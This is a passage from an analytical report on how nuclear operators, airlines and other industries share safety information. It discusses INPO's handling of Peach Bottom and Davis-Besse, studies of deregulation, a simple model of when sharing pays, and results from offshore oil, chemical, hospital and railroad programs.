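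After the shutdown, INPO formed a five-person industry panel, at the chief executive's request, to advise on the plant's recovery. But the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without a proper review by the panel. It also resisted showing INPO the interviews from its internal investigation, which INPO finally saw in December 1987. Witnesses described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or fought with rubber bands and paper balls.

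Pate had briefed the board's committee in August 1987. He thought the recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but the improvements would not last because the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In January 1988 he wrote to the committee that operators and plant managers had lost their positions, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

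INPO asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. NEIL already had a right to see INPO's evaluations of the company's plants, as a condition of insurance. By also involving the co-owners and the NRC, INPO put pressure on the executives through other organizations they depended on. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC also fined the company and some of its employees, as an NRC letter of September 1988 confirms.

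Pate's account comes from one side of the dispute. When Philadelphia Electric forwarded his letter to the NRC, the company wrote that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that it had worked hard on the problems since 1984. But it also accepted full responsibility for failing to solve them.

The case supports Rees more than Devanney. Private warnings and the lowest possible grade did not produce lasting change while the reactors were running and earning money. INPO had much more influence after the NRC closed the plant, and used it to demand more than a plan the NRC would accept. The oil spill commission reports that the industry learned from Peach Bottom that INPO had "a great deal of clout". Later warnings may therefore have worked better, but few are public.

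### How much have the plants improved?

In his slides, Ellis sums up INPO's results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", without units or years. The first pair is usually read as a rise in capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all the time, from 63% to 92%. The second pair refers to scrams, or emergency shutdowns, which fell from about seven a year per plant to none. The last figure is probably workers' combined radiation exposure, because the oil spill commission reports a sixfold reduction in a radiation measure since the 1980s.

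The 92% may be a median capability factor. The capability factor measures how much power a plant was able to produce, whether or not the grid needed it, and on another of Ellis's slides its median stayed between 90.9% and 92.0% from 2007 to 2014. The zero for scrams is probably a median too, which would mean only that at least half of the plants had none. In 2024 INPO was still analyzing what it called an adverse trend in scrams, which it traced to four equipment systems, including the main transformers and those that supply water.

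The figures also measure reliability better than the risk of a catastrophe. A scram is a safety system working as designed. Fewer scrams are still better, because each one means something went wrong and puts demands on other equipment. But a plant can run for years without a scram while a serious problem develops undetected.

Even a real improvement in safety would be hard to attribute to INPO. Every US operator joined at about the same time, so there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. In the same years, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the NRC hired 146 inspectors, trained them more strictly and gained the power to impose harsher penalties. Operators were also gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s.

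The average capacity factor also rises when the worst plants close. If three plants have a capacity factor of 90% and a fourth has 50%, their average is 80%. Closing the fourth raises it to 90%, although no plant has improved. Devanney, who admires INPO's early work, attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants. He credits INPO with much of the rest, including shorter refueling shutdowns.

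The timing is some evidence that the NRC was not solely responsible. According to The Nation, Congress put pressure on the NRC in the 1990s, and the NRC was issuing markedly fewer fines and citations by the end of the decade. The capability factor was still above 90% throughout the period in Ellis's chart, though performance should have suffered if strict enforcement had been the main cause of the improvement. This is only suggestive, because better plants would also have given the NRC less to punish.

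Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modeled INPO's effect on US plants. In the model, INPO's safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This result shows how sharing could make plants more reliable, but a model can't establish how the real plants would have performed without INPO.

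INPO could pay for itself by preventing relatively few shutdowns. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram (an emergency shutdown) costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, so preventing about ten scrams a year among the 104 reactors then running would have roughly covered it. But this leaves out what utilities spend on following INPO's recommendations, which could be much more than their dues. Devanney complains that INPO has no competitors and never has to weigh the cost of its demands against their benefits.

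### Does competition make nuclear plants less safe?

From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the sales to test this fear with difference-in-differences, comparing how safety changed at the plants that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that weren't. If unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold plants, and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of two a year, because the other plants improved by two without being sold. She also adjusted for differences between the plants,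 such as their size and technology. The median sale took place in 2001.

Hausman wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that the sold plants had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and that their workers received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the sold plants increased their output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A plant that runs more has more opportunities for something to go wrong, so the safety results were better than they might look.

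Her explanation is that competition made shutdowns more expensive. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it shuts down. Regulated utilities could often pass their costs on to customers, so they had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

Hausman's safety estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their objections. The evidence for the increase in output is stronger, since Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed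 it with more years of data.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that competition did not make nuclear plants noticeably less safe, and weaker evidence that it made them safer. In her 2011 working paper, Hausman was more cautious than in the published version and concluded that safety "did not deteriorate" and in some cases improved. She also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, that her explanation depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that the owner of a plant about to close for good might skip repairs.

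These studies did not measure information sharing, so they don't show whether the new owners reported fewer events to INPO, lent it fewer people or held back useful details. The sold plants and the others all belonged to INPO, so any benefit that membership gave both groups equally would cancel out of the comparison. The results suggest that plants can stay safe in a competitive market while they belong to INPO and are regulated by the NRC, but not how much sharing contributed or whether it would continue under stronger competition.

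### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water.

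INPO evaluated the plant regularly while the hole was growing, but its evaluations did not uncover the problem. The plant had relevant information, since the NRC had written to plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and the industry had started a program on the deterioration of reactor materials in 1998. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the owner wait until February 2002.

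Davis-Besse, like Peach Bottom, had failed to act on a known danger. But INPO had at least recognized Peach Bottom as a bad plant. The damage at Davis-Besse was hidden under deposits on top of the reactor vessel, and people could see it only if they cleaned the surface. A visiting INPO team can easily miss something that the plant's own staff have not examined.

The NRC missed it as well. SEJ's *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* (2011) noted that after the Fukushima accident, critics cited Davis-Besse as evidence that the NRC was not an aggressive enough regulator. INPO had responded in 2003 with special visits to look for leaks and corrosion at plants with this type of reactor. It later combined these visits with its steam generator inspections and extended them to other parts of the plant, such as buried pipes and tanks.

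### Should INPO's reports be secret?

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so people who live near a nuclear plant can't find out what grade it received. When INPO shares lessons from its evaluations with other members, it removes the plant's name.

In January 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for documents on how INPO passed information to the agency. That September the NRC released most of them but withheld all or part of 18. The group also sued to obtain INPO's reports on events at plants, which INPO gave the NRC on the understanding that the agency would not publish them.

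The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Since 1974, courts had treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm a company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court kept that test for information companies must provide. For information they volunteer, it adopted an easier test, under which an agency can withhold anything the company would not normally make public.

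The court reasoned that a company that volunteers information can stop, and the government would then lose access to it. INPO did not release its event reports to the public, so the NRC could keep them secret. Critical Mass objected that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, and that agencies could now agree to receive information voluntarily just to keep it from the public. The court answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

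Like the airlines, the nuclear industry argues that people speak more frankly in confidence. INPO's evaluators might also soften a report that could become public. If a 4 could cause a political campaign to close a plant, INPO would be under pressure to give the plant a 3 instead.

Peach Bottom offers some support for both sides. Pate's confidential letters to the company were very blunt. But confidentiality did not make the company frank with INPO, and it meant the public did not learn from INPO about the plant's rating of 5 in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an organization that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check either concern because they can't read the evaluations.

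INPO could publish some information without exposing individual workers, such as how many plants receive each grade or how often members fail to carry out mandatory recommendations. That would at least let outsiders see whether INPO's standards were slipping. But it would not help people find out about their local plant, and INPO might resist any step toward publishing each plant's grade.

### Will the new reactor companies join?

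The Department of Energy is running a pilot program for new kinds of reactor, and President Trump set a goal for some of them to sustain a nuclear reaction by July 4, 2026. In April, Camacho reported that only one of the nine participating companies, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open without committing. The other four didn't reply or didn't answer the question.

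Aalo's adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. He added that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought, and that Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said the start-ups want to make money, haven't yet seen INPO make a plant more reliable, and tend to regard it as more red tape. Many of them also have only designs, while INPO's experience is mostly in operating plants.

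INPO's main argument is still that one company's accident would hurt the whole industry. Place also pointed out that the pilot companies are not typical. INPO's supplier program had 11 reactor companies, including newer ones such as TerraPower and X-energy. Another seven had signed nondisclosure agreements, and five more were in early talks. He said these were most of the leading companies in the new market. INPO has also invited newcomers to join a committee that advises it on what they need.

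The pressures that lead utilities to obey INPO are weaker for these companies. Their chief executives don't attend the meetings where INPO reads out the grades. The Price-Anderson Act's shared payments apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so a company with a single very small reactor would not have to help pay for another operator's accident. The pilot reactors operate under Department of Energy authorization instead of an NRC license, and Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not decided what support it would give them.

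Some of these pressures will grow if the companies start selling electricity. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Companies that apply for a license under either of the NRC's two older sets of rules will also have to meet the agency's training requirements, and INPO is adapting its accreditation process for them.

But the NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. That argument doesn't apply to a company that has never joined INPO. It is reasonable for utilities that have belonged for decades, although Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse were both members.

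## When does it pay a company to help a rival avoid accidents?

A company that tells a rival about a near miss bears the cost of telling, while the rival gets most of the benefit. Whether this is worth doing depends largely on what a rival's accident does to the company. A model with two companies makes this easier to see. All its numbers are invented:

- An accident costs the company that has it 1,000.
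- A report from one company cuts the other's probability of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.5%.
- Sharing costs the company that shares 3, in legal exposure and lost advantage.
- A rival's accident costs the company S. If S is negative, the company gains from the accident.

A report is worth 5 to the company that receives it (0.5% of 1,000). The sender pays 3 and gets back 0.5% of S, because the report makes its rival less likely to have an accident. The table shows one company's average gain or loss, compared with neither company sharing.

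| | S = 800 | S = 400 | S = −600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this company shares | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −3 − 3 = −6 |
| Both share | 1 + 5 = 6 | −1 + 5 = 4 | −6 + 5 = −1 |
| Only the rival shares | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If S is 800, sharing pays even if the rival gives nothing back, so nobody has to enforce it.

If S is 400, a company that shares alone loses 1, but if both share, each gains 4. Each would gain 5 by taking the rival's report and withholding its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies want the exchange to exist, but each is tempted to withhold its reports, so someone has to enforce membership.

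If S is −600 because customers switch to the safer company, each company loses 1 even when both share. A government could order these companies to share, but they would have no financial reason to set up an exchange themselves.

With these numbers, sharing pays for a company when S is above 600 if only that company shares, and when S is above −400 if both do. Companies that profit a little from each other's accidents can therefore still be better off if both share, because each gains more from its own improved safety than it loses from its rival's. If sharing cost 1 instead of 3, the two thresholds would fall to 200 and −800.

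When S is 400, the threat of exclusion may be enough to keep companies participating. A company that holds back its report gains 1 this year, but if its rival then stops sharing too, the company loses 4 in every later year. The threat works only if the rival can tell that the company is holding back and both expect to stay in business for years. The threat is also weak if outsiders get most of the benefit anyway, as airlines outside ASIAS do.

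Sharing a report is more likely to be worth its cost in a larger industry, because one report can help many companies. Suppose a company has ten rivals and S is only 100. Sending the report saves the company 0.5 per rival, or 5 in total, which exceeds the cost of 3. This assumes that the report is equally useful to all ten and that sending it to ten companies costs no more than sending it to one.

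The model also leaves out moral concern for the rival's passengers. If S is 400, a company that values preventing the accident at another 200 for their sake would break even by sharing, even if the rival shared nothing in return. Pilots and engineers may well care that much, but their companies' lawyers would still have to approve the sharing.

### What a crash does to other airlines

Economists often estimate S from share prices. In an event study, they estimate how much a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, based on the whole market's movement, and subtract that from the actual movement. The result, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of how investors expect the event to affect the company's profits.

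Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied how accidents affected airlines' share prices and passenger demand. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that their sample included 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985, 62 of them with passengers on board. In those 62, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after the accident. After deregulation in 1978, an airline that crashed also lost passengers equal to about 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, but this estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

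They found almost no effect on other airlines. The eight largest crashes may have raised demand for rivals by 1% for a month, but rivals' share prices did not move. This suggests that S is close to zero. Rose was skeptical of that result, because it would mean that most people who avoided an airline after its crash didn't fly at all.

A near-zero average could also result from two effects that cancel out. Passengers may switch to other airlines, which helps rivals, or become afraid of flying, which hurts them. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated these effects by measuring how much each rival's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. Switching should help the rivals with the most overlap, while fear should hurt even rivals with none. They found evidence of both.

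As another invented example, suppose that fear costs every rival 1% of its value, and that switching gives back 0.2% for every 10 percentage points of overlap. A rival with no overlap loses 1%, one with 50% overlap breaks even, and one with 80% overlap gains 0.6%. S is then positive for distant rivals and negative for close ones. This is a problem for information sharing, because close rivals fly to the same airports, as TWA and United did at Dulles in 1974, and have the most to teach each other.

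Other studies also find that the sign of S varies:

- In Taiwan, according to a study summarized by Savage, an airline that crashed between 1981 and 1999 lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months. Demand for its rivals fell too, by 5%.
- Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, looked at the size of the accident. Rivals' shares fell after large disasters but gained somewhat when few people died, according to a review by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*.
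- Size of airline matters as well. *Mutual Forbearance, Representativeness Heuristic and Airline Safety*, which covers 1984 to 1997, found that passengers did not switch between large airlines after one of them crashed, while small airlines lost passengers. But when a small airline crashed, other small airlines raised their fares, perhaps because they expected its customers to come to them.

Airlines that fly the same aircraft have more reason to worry about each other's accidents. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, and the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose cites a study by Gordon Karels that found the grounding cost American 5.3% of its share value and other airlines with DC-10s 2.9%, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. Much of the damage to the other DC-10 operators seems to have come from the FAA's order, since there is little evidence that passengers avoided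 the aircraft for long. Eight weeks after another DC-10 crashed in 1989, bookings on the type were within 10% of normal.

For aircraft manufacturers, S can be clearly negative. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight events in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal, including the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door panel in midair. Over a three-day window, Boeing's shares fell by an average of 3.7% relative to the market, while Airbus gained 2.1% and Embraer gained 2.5%. Four of the events fell within 11 days in March, so the study counts some price movements more than once.

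Among 55 listed airlines, those with an above-average share of Boeing aircraft lost 1.5% after the same events, and the others gained 1.2%, though the gain is only weakly significant.

If Boeing and Airbus were worth the same, and an Airbus incident would cost Airbus what these incidents cost Boeing, the S for Airbus would be about −570 on the model's scale. Mutual sharing would then pay at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 3. Both companies may be able to sit on CAST because the cost is low, since they mainly contribute engineers' time. A disaster with many deaths might frighten people away from flying altogether, which would make S less negative.

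### What a nuclear accident does to other utilities

The evidence for nuclear power points more consistently to a positive S. Bowen, Castanias and Daley studied 83 utilities after Three Mile Island. The utilities' shares fell by an average of 4% over five weeks, according to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005). Utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity lost 6.6%, and those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied Three Mile Island, lost 6.9%. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that the extra interest investors demanded for holding utility bonds also rose across the industry.

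In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) tracked 17 utilities that operated nuclear plants and 28 that didn't for 60 weeks before and after the accident. They found a lasting loss for shareholders only at General Public Utilities, which owned the plant. But their method could easily miss a loss of a few percent. After the accident, the nuclear group's returns typically varied by about 2.1% from week to week, which adds up to about 16% over 60 weeks if the weeks are independent. When they also allowed for changes in risk, even the owner's loss was no longer statistically significant, although the company had warned shareholders that it might go bankrupt. The study is therefore poor evidence that other utilities lost nothing.

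Chernobyl is a cleaner test, because no US utility had an accident and almost all US reactors were of a different design. Aktar examined 99 US utilities and found that their shares fell an average of 2.1% relative to the market within days, a total loss of more than $7 billion. Utilities without nuclear plants lost almost nothing, while those with more than 40% nuclear power lost 2.6%. Utilities with plants under construction lost 4.5%, and those already in trouble with the NRC or state regulators lost 5.6%. *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices* (Fields and Janjigian, 1989) also found significant losses over 20 days.

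An earlier study of about 70 utilities found the largest losses among those with only a little nuclear power, which Aktar attributes to how that study grouped them. In Aktar's results, the companies that lost most still needed something from a regulator, such as permission to start a plant or to charge customers for it. This suggests that investors mainly feared tighter regulation. As with the DC-10, regulation was probably one of the main ways one company's accident hurt the others.

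Even in nuclear power, however, S was small compared with the cost of a company's own accident. Chen and colleagues' weekly figures add up to a loss of about 87% relative to the market for the owner of Three Mile Island by the end of the period, and 6.6% for other utilities with substantial nuclear capacity. On the model's scale, that is an S of about 75, far below the 600 at which sharing with a single rival pays for itself. This is a rough comparison of two different studies, and it leaves out the fear of losing nuclear power altogether, which share prices a few weeks later may not have captured. But a low S fits how INPO works. If utilities had faced an S of 800, INPO's grades and their link to insurance would have been largely unnecessary as enforcement.

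### Eight conditions for sharing

The model and the two industries' histories suggest eight conditions that make sharing easier to sustain. The ratings in the table are judgments.

| Condition | Why it helps | Airlines | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate: one company's accident damages all of them | Raises S | Weak to moderate; depends on the crash and the aircraft | Strong |
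| Similar technology | Makes each report more useful, and raises S | Strong; many fly the same models to the same airports | Strong among existing plants |
| Safety knowledge separable from commercial advantage | Lowers the cost of sharing | Fairly strong; weaker for manufacturers | Strong; somewhat weaker where utilities compete |
| A regulator in the background | Punishes companies that ignore lessons, and can raise S | Strong | Strong |
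| Legal protection | Lowers the cost of sharing | Strong against the FAA, weak against lawsuits | Moderate; mainly confidentiality |
| A trusted intermediary | Lowers the cost of sharing, and can notice who holds back | Strong: NASA and MITRE | Strong: INPO |
| Countable events | Shows whether sharing works and who is holding back | Strong for flight recordings, weaker for pilots' reports | Strong |
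| A stable membership | Makes exclusion a real threat | Moderate | Strong |

Savage explains why airlines' safety knowledge is separable from their commercial advantage. Passengers can't tell a somewhat safer airline from an ordinary one, so they won't pay more for it. This keeps airlines from offering different levels of safety at different prices, which in theory they should do to reduce price competition. An airline that shares a safety lesson therefore gives up little it could have charged for. Publishing reliable safety rankings could weaken this separation by letting airlines charge for safety. Manufacturers are in a different position because they sell to airlines, which understand aircraft well. A manufacturer can also lose a selling point by disclosing a hazard, as could have happened with the 737 MAX.

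Safety events are easier to count in nuclear power than in aviation, because a scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) is hard to hide and operators must report many other events. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* cites the NRC's oversight program and WANO's performance indicators as evidence of the industry's safety. Airlines can also count events in flight recordings, but the number of pilot reports depends on pilots' willingness to file them.

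Membership is also more stable in nuclear power than in aviation. Even the reactors that changed owners stayed in INPO. Airlines start up, merge and go bankrupt, and pilots' unions can withdraw from reporting programs.

Not all eight conditions have to hold at full strength, because airlines share a great deal of information despite having a weaker shared fate and less stable membership than nuclear operators. Airlines may also gain less from avoiding their own accidents than the model assumes, since insurance covers most of the direct cost. If an accident cost an airline only 500 and S were zero, the airline would lose 0.5 from mutual sharing if sharing cost 3, but gain 1.5 if sharing cost 1. The need to keep the cost of sharing low may explain why aviation has put so much effort into removing names and protecting reports.

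Aviation and nuclear power both have strong regulators, trusted intermediaries and companies that use similar technology, and their safety knowledge is mostly separate from what the companies sell. These conditions may be necessary for sharing, but two industries that share safety information are too few to establish that.

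## What happened when other industries copied these systems?

Industries that meet fewer of the eight conditions for sharing can help show which conditions matter. In the United States, offshore oil companies, chemical manufacturers, hospitals and railroads have each set up a program that resembles INPO or the aviation systems. These programs are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the noncompetition norm transfers to other industries, but the comparison is rough because the industries differ in many other ways and the chemical program deals with pollution as well as accidents.

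### Offshore oil: a safety center inside a lobby group

In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died and about 5 million barrels of oil spilled, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023).

BP, which operated the well, had been slow to learn even from its own accidents. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three dangerous accidents in 2000, and that its chief executive told staff the company would learn from them. Federal investigators found that BP had not made the necessary changes at its refineries worldwide before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

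Contractors that work for many rival oil companies could carry lessons between them. In August 2009 a well off Australia blew out after its cement seal failed. Halliburton had cemented that well, and it later prepared the cement for BP's well in the Gulf. That cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. But the Australian inquiry found that nobody had expected Halliburton to do more than follow the operator's instructions.

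In August 2010, Claims Journal reported that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill might suggest a body based on INPO, in addition to strong federal regulation. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with a nuclear plant, said such a body would have spread the lessons about well pressure and drilling long before the accident. The commission later proposed one. Morse stresses in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for Britain's railways, that the body would have supplemented government regulation.

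The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could lead such an effort, because API lobbies for the industry as well as writing its technical standards. The commission called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", as quoted in *API is compromised says Deepwater report* by Oil Change International, which campaigns against the industry. API replied that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, and that API was developing its own deepwater safety program (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

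The offshore oil and gas industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, according to the American Petroleum Institute (2020). Federal rules require offshore operators to have a safety management system and submit audits of it. The center accredits the auditors, publishes free audit tools, collects data on incidents and near misses, and holds a yearly forum that anyone can attend. Its director, Charlie Williams, said in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) that essentially every audit had used the center's tools and methods.

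The center therefore reaches companies that haven't joined, but it has little power over them. They can use its free tools and keep drilling, whereas a utility that leaves INPO risks losing its insurance and its right to run a reactor.

In May 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations Requires Collective Action* repeated the call for a safety organization with no advocacy role, and suggested making the center independent of API. The National Academies also wanted to require companies working in the Gulf to join. Williams answered that the center had already started many of the programs they recommended. API still administered the center six years later, according to Winter's *Safety first, safety always* (2022).

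The National Academies' 2023 review found that offshore operations had become safer since the spill. The improvement can't all be credited to the center, because since 2010 the government had also created a new offshore regulator and made safety management systems compulsory. According to Safety+Health, the review also found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture. This finding is more damaging to the center, because cooperation was the purpose of copying INPO.

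### Chemicals: members who improved no faster

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with an unfavorable opinion of the industry rose from 40% to 58% during the 1980s. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The companies therefore depended on one another's safety at least as much as airlines do.

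Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The association ran workshops on good practice and relied on members to press one another to improve. But the codes didn't say how much pollution a company should cut, and it could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, nobody outside had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

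King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used mandatory reports of toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored every factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

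Companies that joined in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Over the next six years, the members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies that their data didn't capture, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. It measured only emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or emergency planning.

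The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Responsible Care's members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while companies outside the program sped up. Someone who saw only the total could easily have credited the program with the decline. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to non-members, in which case it helped mainly by embarrassing them.

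King and Lenox attribute the disappointing result to the lack of penalties, which let polluting companies join for the good name and then do little. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from a company's failure often falls on the whole industry instead of the company responsible. This creates the same temptation as in the two-company model. King and Lenox note that INPO dealt with fewer companies, which competed less, and had the NRC's backing. They also point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of how the factories operate. The commission on the oil spill had a similar concern about API.

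The industry later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification. King has since written in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. He cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That may be right, but King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and the emissions data in the 2000 study end too early to show whether members improved faster after outside checks began.

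### Medicine: strong protection and an almost empty national pool

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 let hospitals report mistakes and near misses to patient safety organizations, intermediaries that analyze the reports and send back advice. Health insurers and regulators can't become patient safety organizations. The law generally keeps the reports out of court, even if a patient's lawyer demands them. As written, it gives hospitals stronger protection from lawsuits than airlines have.

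*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a survey by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97% found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent harm. One hospital had received a warning about a malfunctioning medical device. But these are the hospitals' opinions, and the survey did not count injuries.

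The law also called for a national database to combine the reports, as ASIAS does for airlines. The database's public website opened in June 2019, almost 14 years after the law passed. Of the 44 patient safety organizations that told the government in 2023 that they worked with hospitals, only three had sent anything to the database in 2022, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organization told the inspector general that it alone collected 500,000 a year.

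The inspector general found several reasons for this:

- **Doubts about the law.** The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 ruled that the law does not protect reports that hospitals prepare to comply with state rules. A hospital may therefore not know whether a court will treat a particular document as protected.
- **Fear of the government.** HHS oversees the database and also runs Medicare, which can penalize hospitals. A contractor removes identifying details and HHS agencies can't see the originals, but some hospitals still fear that the department will punish them for what they report.
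- **Incompatible records.** The database accepts only one family of formats, and about half of the 44 organizations used it. They also define harm differently, so even a complete pool would be hard to analyze.
- **Little in return.** Converting the data costs money, and the national analysis consists mostly of broad trends that don't help a hospital fix anything. The agency in charge has no power to require anyone to contribute.

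Patients have seen little improvement. The HHS inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own systems missed about half of these cases, so hospitals couldn't share them. The 2025 review concluded that after 20 years the program's promise "remains unfulfilled", although it had achieved important successes within regions and hospital groups.

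In March 2026 HHS OIG closed two of its four recommendations, on involving patients and on clarifying how the database protects its contents. The other two remain open. One is to align the program with the department's other safety work, including by agreeing on definitions of harm. The other is to use newer technology, such as software that lets each organization run the same query on its own records and send in only the results.

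### Railways: the same intermediary, with less trust

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, began testing a Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. As with ASRS, employees send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. A team from the railroad's management, the unions and the regulator then reviews the reports, much like the committees that handle airlines' ASAP reports. Employees are protected from discipline. The test sites were at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Derailments had fallen at one site by the middle of the trial (Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease C3RS Site at Midterm*).

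The regulator made the system a permanent initiative in 2014, and more railroads joined, including Metro-North, a passenger line in the Northeast. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison also couldn't separate the system's effect from that of other safety measures. In the sources they studied, they found only one railroad that formally tracked its fixes and their results.

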